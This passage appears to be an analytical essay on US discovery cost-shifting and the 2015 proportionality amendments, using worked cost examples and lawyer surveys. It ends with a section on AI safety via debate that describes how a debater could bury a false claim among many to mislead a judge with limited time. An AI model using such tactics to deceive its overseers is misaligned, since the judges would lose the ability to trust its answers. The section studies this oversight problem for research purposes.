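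Lawson appealed to the district judge, first over the decision to shift costs and then over the amount, and lost both times. Melgren (2021), in *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc*, breaks the award into $449,999.21 for the outside vendor and $304,030.25 for Spirit's lawyers. Lawson also had to pay $94,407.25 for documenting the bill. He argued that the review had found some useful evidence, but Melgren had already concluded that "what little fruit would come from the search" did not justify leaving the whole cost with Spirit. When Lawson cited a 2014 ruling that such costs normally stay with the responding party, Melgren noted that the rule-makers had clarified judges' power to shift them in 2015.

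Unlike in *Zubulake*, the documents came from employees' ordinary files rather than backup tapes, and Lawson had to pay for the lawyers' review. Scheindlin worried that a party spending someone else's money on review would not economize. That concern has less force here because Spirit paid as the work went on without knowing whether it would be reimbursed. Mitchell also examined the time records and cut one lawyer's hours by a quarter.

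Lawson was an unusual plaintiff because Elliott had paid him tens of millions of dollars and was financing his lawsuit. The dismissed scheduler in the earlier example, whose whole claim was for $150,000, would have dropped even a good request at the first warning.

### Rulings from 2023 to 2025

Three lawyers at the firm Redgrave reviewed recent orders for the Washington Legal Foundation (2025). They write that cost-shifting is still the exception, and most of the motions they discuss failed.

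The largest recent award is in the *Allergan* breast implant litigation in New Jersey, where in March 2025 a district judge upheld an order that the plaintiffs pay more than $700,000 for scanning paper records. The defendants had offered to let the plaintiffs inspect the paper and had warned that they would seek the cost of scanning, but the plaintiffs would neither inspect it nor narrow their request. The plaintiffs objected that the magistrate judge had not applied the *Zubulake* factors or the similar ones in Rule 26(b). The district judge replied that those factors are only one way of showing undue expense.

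This is reasonable if the plaintiffs' request covered all the paper documents. If the defendants offered whole files to avoid the trouble of sorting them, the plaintiffs paid to scan documents they had never asked for.

In the *Tasigna* drug litigation in Florida, the manufacturer, Novartis, spent more than $335,000 removing patients' identities from clinical trial data that the plaintiffs' expert then found unusable. In 2023 the court made the plaintiffs pay $75,000 of that cost, about 22 percent, because both sides should have discussed the cost and format earlier.

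In June 2025 a New York court refused to shift costs in *Nanjing CIC v. Schwartz* because the party asking had not shown that its documents were in an inaccessible format, the threshold Scheindlin had set. In four rulings from 2023, judges skipped that threshold and considered proportionality directly, but still refused to shift costs. In one of them, *Bilek v. Federal Insurance*, the defendant had offered no invoices, sworn statements or search results to support its request.

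In *Lawson* and *Allergan*, the requesting party knew in advance that it might have to pay and had turned down a cheaper option. A warning is useful even if the court never orders payment, because it makes the requesting party consider the cost while it can still change the request.

### What the winner can recover

A party that wins its case can also try to recover its discovery costs. IAALS's *Allocating the Costs of Discovery* distinguishes cost-shifting from a "loser pays" system, which IAALS thinks the United States is unlikely to adopt. The winner of a federal case can normally recover its "costs", but 28 U.S.C. 1920 limits these to a short list. The list includes court fees, certain transcripts and the cost of making copies that were "necessarily obtained for use in the case", but not lawyers' fees.

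Companies that won cases began asking to recover their electronic discovery bills as the cost of making copies. The best-known ruling on this is *Race Tires America v. Hoosier Racing Tire Corp.*, decided by the federal appeals court in Philadelphia in 2012. The defendants had won an antitrust case, and the trial court had allowed them to recover more than $365,000 in charges from electronic discovery vendors. The appeals court cut this to about $30,000, allowing the charges for scanning paper and converting files to the agreed format but not those for collecting, processing and searching the data. The judges reasoned that when documents were on paper, a winner could recover the price of photocopies but not the cost of finding the pages to copy.

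The winner therefore still pays most of its own discovery costs. The small part it recovers depends on the number of files it converted, so the statute gives a responding party no reason to produce less. A losing plaintiff may even owe slightly more because the production was huge.

### Why free requests lead to too many

The economic argument against the default is that people ask for too much of anything that someone else pays for. Judge Frank Easterbrook applied this argument to discovery in a 1989 article, as did the law and economics scholars Robert Cooter and Daniel Rubinfeld in the 1990s.

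The engineer in the earlier example is choosing how many managers' mailboxes to request. The company's search terms match 8,000 emails in each mailbox. At $1.50 an email, the company spends $12,000 reading them and sends her the 1,000 responsive ones, which her lawyers read for $1,500. The best mailbox would add $50,000 to what she can expect to win. The next five would add $25,000, $9,000, $4,000, $2,000 and $500.

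If a mailbox is worth *v* to her, costs *r* to read and costs the company *c* to produce, then under the default she asks for it whenever

*v* > *r*

If she has to pay for the production as well, she asks only when

*v* > *r* + *c*

Under the default, she asks for five mailboxes, because each is worth more to her than the $1,500 she pays for it. If she has to pay both sides' costs, she asks for two, because only two are worth more than $13,500. The third, fourth and fifth mailboxes add $15,000 to her expected recovery and cost the two sides $40,500. She pays only $4,500 of that under the default, so she comes out ahead without abusing the system.

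Her request also pressures the company to settle. Answering it would cost $60,000, so the company should be willing to pay almost that much to avoid answering, even if the emails would help the company. Easterbrook called requests "impositional" when a party makes them because of the cost they impose on the other side.

Cooter and Rubinfeld proposed a compromise in which the responding party pays up to a certain point and the requesting party pays after that. If the company pays for the first two mailboxes, the engineer still stops at two, but she spends $3,000 instead of $27,000. Mitchell did something similar when she let Lawson use up Spirit's fair share and then charged him for the rest. The difficulty is choosing that point. The engineer has to pay for the second mailbox if the judge sets it at one, while setting it at five changes nothing.

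### The case for requester-pays and the access-to-justice objection

In the journal *Judicature*, Vail and Dahl (2015) debated whether the requesting party should pay for discovery by default. Alex Dahl, general counsel of Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group of defense lawyers and corporations, argued that it should, because the person who asks for something is in the best position to know what it is worth. He said judges usually know less than the parties, and compared them to a third party at a restaurant deciding whether a diner's side dish is worth the price when someone else is paying. If the requesting party had to pay, he argued, its willingness would show that the documents mattered, and the judge would rarely need to get involved. Dahl also said that the drafters of the 1938 rules never considered who should pay, because business records were then on paper and cost little to produce.

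John Vail, a lawyer and former vice president of the Center for Constitutional Litigation, replied that the problem affects a small group of cases. In April 2015 he searched a legal database and found 304 federal rulings since 1995 that discussed cost-shifting in discovery, a tiny share of all cases. Most seemed to involve large companies on both sides. He argued that discovery costs are modest in most federal cases and that rule-makers should not write general rules for special cases. The surveys of closed cases described earlier support his claim that costs are usually modest. Dahl's evidence for a general problem included a figure from a business group's report that liability costs in the United States are 2.6 times the eurozone average, but those costs include far more than discovery.

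Vail's main objection was about access to justice. Citizens have a duty to testify, and courts do not excuse them because it is inconvenient or expensive. A person who is sued has to say what she remembers. A corporation's memory is in its documents, and Vail saw no reason why an opponent should have to pay to see them. Under a requester-pays rule, people suing corporations would pay most of the cost, because the corporations have most of the documents. Scheindlin had made the same point about cases like Zubulake's, warning that cost-shifting "may effectively end discovery" when individuals sue large companies.

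Dahl answered that a requester-pays rule should protect people who cannot afford necessary discovery. He added that the high cost of litigation under the present system also deters some people from bringing good claims. He accepted the duty to testify but thought courts lose public respect when they impose burdens that are not worth it.

Dahl did not say who would qualify for protection, which weakens that reply. Zubulake had earned more than most plaintiffs ever will, but she was unemployed and suing for millions. To decide whether she could pay, a judge would have to examine her finances, her lawyers' finances and the value of her claim, which is much the same work Dahl wanted to spare judges. Many plaintiffs' lawyers also advance the costs and recover them only if they win. They might do that for a $15 million claim but probably not for the scheduler's.

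The comparison with a restaurant also fails. A restaurant wants to sell the dish and loses customers if it charges too much. The company does not want the engineer to have the damaging email, she cannot get it from anyone else, and the company decides how much work goes into producing it. If she pays, the company gains by making the bill as large as possible.

### Who pays when a party buries documents

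The company in the example has two other ways to answer a request for a mailbox of 40,000 emails. It could read them all, remove the few privileged ones and send the rest, or it could send them all unread. The table gives the cost of each option for one mailbox, ignoring the privileged emails and assuming that the engineer's lawyers read everything they receive. The surplus is the 39,000 emails that do not answer her request.

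| Who pays | Company sends the 1,000 responsive emails | Company reads and sends all 40,000 | Company sends all 40,000 unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs (the default) | Company $12,000, engineer $1,500 | Company $60,000, engineer $60,000 | Company $0, engineer $60,000 |
| Engineer pays for everything | Company $0, engineer $13,500 | Company $0, engineer $120,000 | Company $0, engineer $60,000 |
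| Default, but company pays her to read the surplus | Company $12,000, engineer $1,500 | Company $118,500, engineer $1,500 | Company $58,500, engineer $1,500 |

Under the default, a company that insists on reading its email before sending it has a good reason to narrow the search, because reading the whole mailbox costs it five times as much. If the engineer pays for everything, the company no longer has that reason. It can read the whole mailbox and send her the bill, and at $120,000 even the best mailbox is not worth asking for. Requester-pays would reduce over-broad requests, but it would also let the company over-produce at no cost to itself.

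The default does not prevent burying either, since the engineer would still have to pay $60,000 to read a mailbox worth $50,000 to her. Scheindlin recommended saving money through agreements to return privileged messages sent by mistake, but these agreements also make it safer for a company to send documents it hasn't read.

Only the rule in the last row makes sorting the company's cheapest choice. A judge could estimate the surplus cheaply from a random sample. Pham's ruling in *Raymond James* came close to this rule, but it depended on an earlier court order. Rule 26(c)(1)(B) is a poor basis for such a charge because protective orders are meant mainly to protect the side answering a request.

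If a company had to pay for every irrelevant email it sent, it would withhold the doubtful ones, including some the engineer needs. When a reviewer is unsure whether an email is responsive, sending it might cost the company $1.50, while withholding it costs nothing unless someone finds out. A judge could reduce this risk by charging only when, for example, more than half of a random sample is irrelevant, so the company could send some doubtful emails without being charged. A designer who penalizes an AI debater for length would face the same risk that it leaves out something the judge needs.

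## Judging whether the 2015 limits reduced burying

No published study seems to have measured whether burying became less common after December 2015. Researchers have counted the court opinions that apply proportionality, read some of them closely, and asked lawyers what changed. Nearly all of this work concerns requests, objections and cost. It can help show whether the amendments changed how much a party may demand, but a company that receives a narrow request can still bury the answer.

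### What a study would have to measure

The most direct measure compares what a party produced with what its opponent used. If the engineer's employer sends 5,000 emails and her lawyers use 50 of them in depositions, motions and settlement talks, the ratio is 100 to 1. If the employer sends 500,000 and her lawyers use the same 50, it is 10,000 to 1. A rise in this ratio across many cases would suggest more over-production. Over-broad requests can also raise it, so a researcher would need to know what the opponent asked for.

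Complaints about document dumps are a poor guide to how often burying happens, although they are easier to count because they appear in court records. A party complains only if it notices the dump and thinks a judge will help. Suppose companies bury documents in 100 cases a year, and their opponents notice in 20 and complain in 10. If burying fell to 50 cases, but better search tools let opponents notice it in 20 of those and they again complained in half, there would still be 10 complaints.

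A researcher could also look for important documents that a party found late, by comparing the date it received each one with the date it first used it. A party that buries documents wants a long gap, preferably one that runs past the main depositions. This measure misses the documents nobody ever found, but a second review of the same production can give an estimate of those. Suppose the lawyers in a closed case found 8 important documents and a fresh review finds 12, of which 6 are the same. If the two searches were independent, the estimated total is

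8 × 12 / 6 = 16

Together, the two searches found 14 different documents, so by this estimate both missed about 2 others. The true number is probably higher, because a document that is hard for one reviewer to find tends to be hard for another. Nobody has published such a study, perhaps partly because parties usually keep their productions confidential and a second review was very expensive until recently.

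Burying is also probably uncommon, so a study would need many cases. If it occurred in 2 percent of cases before the amendments and 1 percent afterwards, a researcher would need roughly 2,300 cases from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. These rates are hypothetical because the rule-makers never established a real one.

### Closed cases from 2008 and 2018

The best evidence on discovery before the amendments comes from the *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey* (Lee and Willging, 2009), which the Federal Judicial Center carried out for the Duke conference. Lee and Willging sampled lawyers from federal cases that had ended in the last quarter of 2008 and asked each of them about that case. About 47 percent replied, and 2,371 of those who replied reported some discovery.

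More than 60 percent of the lawyers, including two out of three who represented defendants, said that discovery had generated the "right amount" of information. The median cost of a whole case, including lawyers' fees, was $15,000 for plaintiffs and $20,000 for defendants. Discovery cost the median plaintiff 1.6 percent of what was at stake, and the median defendant 3.3 percent. In the most expensive 5 percent of cases, each side spent about $300,000 or more.

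Electronic files caused problems in roughly 8 to 10 percent of cases with discovery. Someone requested the files in 30 to 40 percent of cases with discovery, and about a quarter of those had a problem. The most common problem was a dispute over the burden of producing the files, which the parties could not settle without a judge. In about one in five cases with electronic discovery, nobody used the files.

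Given these figures, the average effect of the 2015 limits would probably be small even if they worked well, because most cases had little excess to remove. A researcher should therefore look for savings among the expensive cases. The survey is less useful as a baseline for burying, because a lawyer who never found a damaging memo in a large production could easily have reported that she received the right amount of information. The unused files are also weak evidence of burying, since many cases settle before anyone needs them.

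According to the *Litigation Cost Survey of Major Companies*, parties to major cases that went to trial in 2008 produced an average of 4,980,441 pages and marked 4,772 as exhibits, or one page in about 1,040. The survey covered 37 Fortune 200 companies, as Law Department Management Blog's *Wondering about dramatic data on litigation costs in relation to profits* notes, and only some of them could give figures for individual cases. Companies of that size have an interest in limiting discovery because they produce far more documents than most of their opponents, and the survey's text argues that broad discovery is not worth its cost.

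The blog also questions the survey's finding that the companies spent 16 to 24 cents on U.S. litigation for each dollar of profit in 2008. According to the blog, the median legal department spends about a fifth of one cent per dollar of revenue on litigation fees and expenses. For both figures to hold, profits would have to be only about 1 percent of revenue. The 37 companies may be unusual, but that would make them a poor baseline.

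Even an accurate ratio of pages to exhibits cannot identify burying. Lawyers mark few exhibits because a jury can absorb only so much, and they use many other documents to prepare witnesses or decide what to settle for. If the engineer's lawyers marked all 20 decisive emails, the production of 5,000 would have a ratio of 250 to 1, and the production of 500,000 would have a ratio of 25,000 to 1. The industry average falls between the two. Over-production raises the ratio, so a company that buries documents raises a statistic that other companies cite as proof of over-broad requests.

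Ten years after the Center's survey, the Bolch Judicial Institute at Duke University's law school asked lawyers whose federal cases had ended in the last quarter of 2018 many of the same questions. Only 91 replied to its *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019), and the Institute warned that this was too few for meaningful conclusions. If 2 percent of cases involved a document dump, 91 cases would include about two.

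The answers mostly resemble those of 2009. A party requested electronic files in 33 of 89 cases (37 percent). Three of 31 lawyers (10 percent) said nobody used the files, compared with about 20 percent in the earlier survey. With so few answers, the true figure could be from about 3 to 25 percent, so the drop is not evidence of improvement. Discovery seemed cheaper, as 45 of 65 lawyers put it at 15 percent or less of the cost of the case, but the sample included cases with no discovery, which may explain the difference.

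The Institute asked lawyers how much electronic information their own clients had produced. This question was the most relevant to burying, and lawyers had the most trouble answering it. Of the 17 who answered, 8 could not say. Seven estimated the volume in megabytes, one in gigabytes and one in terabytes, a range from hundreds of pages to hundreds of millions. A better study would get the volumes from the companies that process the files, since lawyers on the producing side often do not know them.

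### Three readings of the amendments

Lawyers and scholars disagree about what the amendments did, partly because they began with different complaints. Many defense lawyers, who had hoped for relief from over-broad requests, think the amendments curbed excessive discovery. The fullest record of such views is the Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Survey of Counsel Concerning 2015 Discovery Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2019), to which 503 lawyers replied. One respondent wrote that proportionality had made a significant difference in "curtailing wide-ranging, largely irrelevant fishing expeditions" and had led plaintiffs' lawyers to write more focused requests. On this view, parties lost no discovery they were entitled to. *Proportionality Today* similarly describes the amendment as restoring the scope of discovery that the rule-makers had always intended.

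Others think the amendments changed little, and some of them are relieved. According to *The End of an Era?*, a law journal article, many people feared that the amendments would undermine the simple, merits-driven procedure of the original rules, but this did not happen. Ciulla is more critical in *A Disproportionate Response?*, arguing that the evidence for widespread over-discovery was poor and that the new Rule 26(b) would do little to change practice even if the problem were real. Some defense lawyers agree that little has changed and are unhappy about it. Ten years after the amendments, Hollingsworth LLP wrote that companies facing mass litigation were still "inundated by oppressive discovery".

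Many plaintiffs' lawyers think the amendments gave the side that holds the facts a new ground for withholding them. One lawyer in the Bolch survey called proportionality corporate defendants' "new boilerplate objection to everything". Another, who represents low-wage employees, said the standard was unfair to them because a year's wages is everything to the client but a small sum to a court weighing the amount in controversy. These clients usually know only their immediate manager and not who made the decision, so they need the company's documents more than most plaintiffs do, yet the size of their claims entitles them to fewer.

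Reda generalizes this argument in *Producing Procedural Inequality Through the Empirical Turn*, writing that any higher barrier to discovery helps the side that already has the evidence. She also argues that the Advisory Committee misread its own data because it wanted to appear neutral. In her view, a rule about access to information always favors someone, and rule-makers should debate openly whom it should favor. The Center's 2009 figures support part of her criticism, since they show that most lawyers thought the amount of discovery was right.

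All three groups mainly discuss requests and refusals. The defense lawyer who welcomed narrower requests did not claim that companies now produce documents in a more useful form, and the employees' lawyer complained about documents she did not receive.

### What court opinions can show

The earliest evidence that the 2015 limits had a large effect is the number of court opinions applying them. In *Mountain or Molehill?*, Baicker-McKee (2017) found a "staggering change", soon after the new text took effect, in how often courts and parties used proportionality to eliminate or narrow burdensome discovery of relevant material. The data on the other amendments were more ordinary. He warned that the figures could not show whether the change would last, and called it "at least a short-term seismic shift".

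Kroll Ontrack's *2016 Ediscovery Case Law* reports that opinions on proportionality rose 60 percent in 2016. The company sold electronic discovery services, so it had a commercial reason to persuade lawyers that the law had changed. The count is limited to opinions the company chose to track, and only 4 percent of those concerned cost.

A rise in the number of proportionality opinions is weak evidence that outcomes changed. After December 2015, lawyers had to argue about proportionality because it was part of the definition of what a party may obtain. A judge who would have called a request "unduly burdensome" in 2014 could call it "disproportionate" in 2016 and issue the same order. The count would rise even though the parties received the same documents.

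*Application of the New "Proportionality" Discovery Rule in Class Actions* (Klonoff, 2018) examines the outcomes of discovery disputes in class actions, lawsuits in which a few people sue on behalf of many. Klonoff read all of the roughly 135 opinions published from December 1, 2015 to April 30, 2018 in which either side in a proposed class action had moved to compel discovery and the court had applied the new rule. He chose class actions because plaintiffs in them tend to request a lot of discovery, so a strong new limit should show up there. He acknowledged that a large class also makes expensive discovery easier to justify.

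Klonoff concluded that the amendment had had "little impact" in these cases. Judges said the basic principles had not changed and kept citing older rulings. They examined requests closely in light of each complaint, sent the parties back to negotiate, and ordered samples. They were especially generous with discovery on whether the case could proceed as a class action. When plaintiffs lost, it was often because of poor lawyering. In about 15 percent of the opinions, the defendant sought discovery from the plaintiffs, which neither side had predicted.

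He describes his study as anecdotal and says that opinions cannot show whether some plaintiffs decided not to sue, asked for less, or gave up more when negotiating with the other side. His own role matters too, because he served on the Advisory Committee from 2011 to 2017 and helped adopt the amendments. The Committee had said that it was not changing the parties' duties, and he found that it had not. The study also has no comparable set of opinions from before 2015, so its comparison with earlier practice depends on his knowledge of the older cases.

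The effects he could not see are probably larger than those he could. Suppose that before the amendment judges usually allowed searches of about six mailboxes, and lawyers fought over requests for five to seven. Afterwards judges allow about three, so lawyers fight over requests for two to four. If judges grant half of the motions in both periods, a reader of the opinions will see careful, fact-specific rulings and the same success rate, even though discovery has halved. To see the difference, the reader would have to count mailboxes or documents.

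Published opinions also show only a small part of what happens in litigation. Klonoff cites a count of 2,354 class actions filed in or moved to federal court in the first six months of 2007. At that rate there would have been about 11,000 during his study, or more than 80 for every opinion he read. He infers from the small number of opinions that the predicted surge in motions did not happen. That is reasonable, but his count misses disputes that judges settle by phone without a written opinion.

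A researcher could avoid relying on opinions by counting all the motions to compel on court dockets each month and testing whether the trend changed in December 2015, a method called an interrupted time series. This works only if nothing else that affects the number of motions changed at about the same time. But the 2015 amendments also encouraged judges to require a conference before any motion, which would reduce motions even if refusals became more common. Individual courts also had their own rules, and several lawyers in the Bolch survey said their districts had already required specific objections or pre-motion conferences for years.

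Docket data on requests for protective orders are similarly hard to interpret. Bloomberg Law's *Is Proportionality Easing Need for Protective Orders?* (2023) treats them as a sign that lawyers have put proportionality into practice. But a company that wants to withhold documents can object and wait for the other side to file a motion. If objecting became easier after 2015, companies would need fewer protective orders, so the same data would also fit the complaint of the plaintiffs' lawyers.

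### What 503 lawyers reported

In January 2019, the Bolch Judicial Institute surveyed members of seven bar organizations about the amendments. The organizations included some that mainly represent plaintiffs, such as the National Employment Lawyers Association, and some that mainly represent defendants, such as the Defense Research Institute. Of the lawyers who replied, 180 usually represented plaintiffs, 241 defendants, and 82 both about equally.

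About 52 percent of respondents said proportionality had not changed costs, while 27 percent reported savings and 21 percent reported increases. Lawyers disagreed much more about fairness. Of 175 plaintiffs' lawyers, 94 called the effect unfair or very unfair, compared with 9 of 238 defense lawyers.

| What the lawyers reported | Plaintiffs' lawyers | Defense lawyers | Lawyers for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
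| The proportionality rule's effect was unfair | 54% | 4% | 6% |
| Its effect was fair | 11% | 43% | 41% |
| It raised costs | 42% | 9% | 10% |
| It reduced costs | 10% | 36% | 37% |
| Courts usually or always make the requesting party show proportionality first | 53% | 21% | 27% |
| Parties seldom or never give specific grounds for objecting | 44% | 16% | 11% |
| Parties seldom or never disclose what they withhold | 61% | 42% | 41% |
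| Parties seldom or never ask first for the most important information | 35% | 38% | 36% |

Lawyers who represent both plaintiffs and defendants are a useful check because they have less reason to favor either side. Their answers on fairness and cost are close to those of the defense lawyers, which is some evidence that the rule does not simply help defendants. But these lawyers may handle many disputes between companies, where both sides hold documents and can bargain, while the employees' lawyers are describing cases in which only one side holds documents.

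The plaintiffs' lawyers have more support on the disclosure of withheld material. About 49 percent of all lawyers surveyed said that parties seldom or never disclose what they are withholding. Among defense lawyers, 42 percent agreed, even though their own clients usually have that duty. Some of them may have meant that their clients seldom withhold anything. But the 2015 change to Rule 34 required parties to state whether they were withholding material, and in many cases the requesting party apparently still could not tell what it had not received.

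More than half of the plaintiffs' lawyers said that courts usually or always make the party seeking discovery prove proportionality, which seems to contradict Klonoff's finding that courts had not done so. Both could be right if judges informally expect a justification that they would not demand in a written opinion. One lawyer wrote that courts dislike discovery disputes and so the burden is "implicitly placed on the party compelling discovery".

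The last row of the table is the survey's closest measure of the size of requests. Only 17 percent of all the lawyers said that parties usually or always begin with the information most likely to decide the central issues and ask for more later if they need it. The three groups agreed on this, including defense lawyers, who would have been the first to notice if the limits had led requesting parties to narrow their requests.

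All of these percentages are less reliable because lawyers chose whether to answer the survey, and those with strong feelings about the amendments had more reason to. The Institute's description of its method omits the number of lawyers who received the survey, so a response rate can't be calculated from it. The overall results also depend on the mix of lawyers, which makes the differences between groups more informative than the totals. About 22 percent of respondents called the proportionality rule's effect unfair. If each group had answered the same way but the sample had included no lawyers who represent both sides, the figure would have been 29 percent with equal numbers of plaintiffs' and defense lawyers, and 14 percent with one plaintiffs' lawyer for every four defense lawyers.

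A separate problem is that the Institute asked how the amendments affected how often something happened, but for most questions it offered the answers "always", "usually", "no change", "seldom" and "never". All of these except "no change" describe how often a thing happens, so a lawyer whose opponents have never disclosed withheld material, before 2015 or since, could truthfully choose either "never" or "no change". One lawyer who was otherwise positive about the amendments complained that the answers "do not clearly match the questions".

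The question about discovery motions was worse. Lawyers could say that the frequency of motions had been "enhanced" or "worsened", but "enhanced" could mean more motions or fewer, so the 116 who chose it could have meant opposite things. The only clear result is that two-thirds answered "no change". The tabulation also has errors. The report of the results gives plaintiffs' lawyers as 39.53 percent of the total, but 180 of 503 is 35.8 percent.

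The answers on cost-shifting show how much these defects matter. About 8 percent of lawyers, including 13 percent of plaintiffs' lawyers and 5 percent of defense lawyers, said that courts usually or always order requesting parties to pay some of the costs. The 8 percent figure is hard to believe because reported awards are so rare. Some plaintiffs' lawyers may have been reporting threats of cost-shifting, or how strongly they objected to it. Answers about how often courts do something should probably be read as a rough measure of opinion unless a second source supports them.

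None of the 16 questions covers over-production, the number of documents received, or important documents found late. A lawyer whose opponent sent two million disorganized pages could report this only in the comments.

One lawyer's comment does concern the quality of productions. The 2015 package encouraged parties to seek orders under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d), which let a party hand over a privileged document without giving up the privilege. The lawyer complained that the rule had relieved opponents of any duty to check promptly what they had produced, and that they had withdrawn documents as privileged before trial, after lawyers had relied on them in depositions. Encouraging these orders is the one part of the package that may have increased over-production, because the orders make it safer to send unread files. About 20 percent of lawyers said that courts usually or always issue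 them, and half saw no change.

### Why less volume may not mean less burying

A limit on requests can reduce the number of documents a party receives without making the important ones easier to find. In the engineer's case, the company holds 500,000 emails, 20 of which are decisive. The table compares four productions, again assuming that each email her lawyers read costs $1.50.

| What the company sends | Emails | Decisive emails | Cost of reading all | Average cost of finding the first decisive email | Chance that a random 1,000 include one |
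|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 500,000 | 20 | $750,000 | $36,000 | 4% |
| One-fifth, chosen without regard to importance | 100,000 | 4 | $150,000 | $30,000 | 4% |
| One-fifth, from the managers who made the decision | 100,000 | 20 | $150,000 | $7,100 | 18% |
| 4,000 relevant but harmless emails, refusing the rest | 4,000 | 0 | $6,000 | None to find | 0% |

The judge who cuts the request by a fixed proportion reduces the volume by 80 percent but leaves one decisive email in every 25,000. The company saves most of its processing cost, which is a real benefit. But the engineer's lawyers still have to read almost as many emails to find the first decisive one, and only four are left to find. Measured by volume alone, this would be a large success, even though the decisive emails are as well hidden as before.

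If the limit instead directs the search to the managers who made the decision, the volume falls by the same amount, but the decisive emails become five times as concentrated, so finding the first one costs about a fifth as much. A limit can therefore reduce burying when it selectively excludes unimportant material. A judge can set such a limit only if she knows which managers made the decision, and the engineer may need discovery to find that out.

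In the last row, the company has used proportionality to refuse most of the request, perhaps by objecting to the mailboxes or the months that contain the damaging messages. Every simple measure improves, because the company produces 99 percent less, the engineer's lawyers can read everything for $6,000, and she has no document dump to complain about. But she is worse off than when the company sent everything, because a careful search might then have found the messages.

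A company that wants to keep a memo from its opponent can bury it among other documents or refuse to produce it, and a rule that makes refusal easier changes which method it prefers. The other side may find a buried memo by searching well, or may file a motion and win if the company refuses. The withholding statement in Rule 34 should make refusal riskier by alerting the requesting party that documents are being withheld. If many parties omit the statement, as lawyers reported in the Bolch Judicial Institute's survey, refusal is safer than the rule-makers intended, and a fall in burying could mean only that companies had switched to refusing.

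A requesting party may respond to refusals by asking for more than it needs. One plaintiffs' lawyer wrote that judges split the difference so often that he had to consider asking for "twice as much" to get enough. If many lawyers do the same, refusals lead to broader requests, which give the company an excuse to send everything. The limit could then increase both refusals and over-production.

A study that measured all of these things together could tell the three readings apart, because they predict different patterns.

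| If the amendments | Pages produced | Share of pages used | Dump complaints | Important documents found late or through another source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curbed excess | Fall | Rises | Fall | No increase |
| Changed little | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Gave a new ground for refusing | Fall | Rises or no change | Fall | Increase |

These predictions assume that nothing else changes, which is unlikely. Companies store more email and chat messages each year, so the number of pages produced could rise even if the limits worked. A researcher would have to compare that number with the amount of data a company holds, or compare similar cases in courts that applied the amendments strictly and courts that applied them loosely.

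Only the last column distinguishes curbing excessive discovery from making requests easier to refuse. It is also the hardest to fill in, because documents that a company successfully withholds rarely come to light. They occasionally do when a former employee keeps a copy, a regulator obtains the same files, or a second lawsuit covers the same events. A researcher could collect pairs of lawsuits against the same company and check whether documents from one should have appeared in the other. The sample would be small and unusual, since most companies never face a second lawsuit over the same events, but it would provide more direct evidence about concealment than any count of opinions.

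## Setting length limits in an AI debate

AI debate is meant for questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. A person who asks one system a hard question may get a convincing wrong answer. In a debate, a second system of about equal ability tries to win by showing what is wrong with that answer. The judge has limited time to read, so most designs include a length limit, which caps the words, characters, quotations or turns a debater may use.

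### How the game works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two debaters see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's win is the other's loss. Developers would train the system by having it debate copies of itself and rewarding it for winning.

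"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which the judge asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply answers the previous statement instead of listing everything about beaches and weather, and the exchange ends when one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

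Irving and his co-authors base their debate proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater trained to win should learn to tell the truth, because an opponent would expose its lies. They present the claim as something to test for each kind of question.

They also explain why a debate can be short when the full argument is long. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice must then state how many are below 500,000, which also determines her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. After about 20 such steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

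Irving and colleagues show that, in theory, this method could let a judge who can do only quick checks settle any problem in a large class called PSPACE, which includes finding the best move in any board game with a limited number of turns. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which in the prime number example means that Bob always knows which half is wrong.

### Why one proven flaw is enough

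In competitive debating, judges penalize a speaker who leaves an opponent's argument unanswered, so a speaker can gain by making more arguments than the other side has time to answer. Irving and colleagues propose that in AI debate, by contrast, a debater should need to show a flaw in only one of its opponent's arguments, however many there are.

Under this rule, extra claims are a risk to the debater who makes them. Suppose each claim has a probability *q* of containing a flaw that the opponent can prove. A debater who makes *n* claims escapes with probability

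(1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is 2 percent, a debater escapes 82 percent of the time when it makes 10 claims and 45 percent when it makes 40. A debater trained to win would learn to make only the claims it needs.

The rule depends on judges following it. Irving and his co-authors worry that if a debater makes one moving point and one weak point, a human judge may still believe the moving one after the opponent proves the weak one misleading. The rule also suits some arguments badly, because a case built from several pieces of weak evidence can survive the loss of one. The researchers suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

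### An invented example with forty claims

In this invented example, two AI systems debate whether a bridge design is safe, and each may write 1,000 words. The design is unsafe. One debater defends it with 40 claims of 25 words each. One of those claims is false, and the conclusion depends on all of them. Rebutting a claim takes 100 words, because the opponent has to identify the claim, give the evidence against it and explain why it matters, so the opponent has room for 10 rebuttals.

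The defender wins if the judge counts unanswered claims, because at least 30 go unanswered even if the opponent knows which one is false. If one proven flaw is enough to decide the debate, an opponent who knows the false claim can refute it in the first 100 words and use the other 900 to make the refutation clearer.

An opponent who has to guess does much worse. If it picks 10 of the 40 claims at random, it has a 25 percent chance of including the false one. The rest of its objections are wrong, and the judge may hold them against it. If the defender needed two false claims to reach the conclusion, the chance of picking at least one rises to 44 percent, and with four it rises to 70 percent.

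Changing the word limit equally for both sides doesn't help the judge, because the opponent can still answer only one claim in four. At 500 words each, the defender makes 20 claims and the opponent rebuts 5. At 2,000 words each, the defender makes 80 and the opponent rebuts 20. Separate limits would help. If the defender could make only 10 claims and the opponent had 1,000 words, the opponent could answer all of them.

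A shorter word limit leaves the opponent fewer claims to check before it speaks, but the limit restricts what a debater writes, not how long it thinks. If the opponent can check all 40 claims privately, it knows which one is false and wins. Guessing is a problem only when it cannot check them all.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

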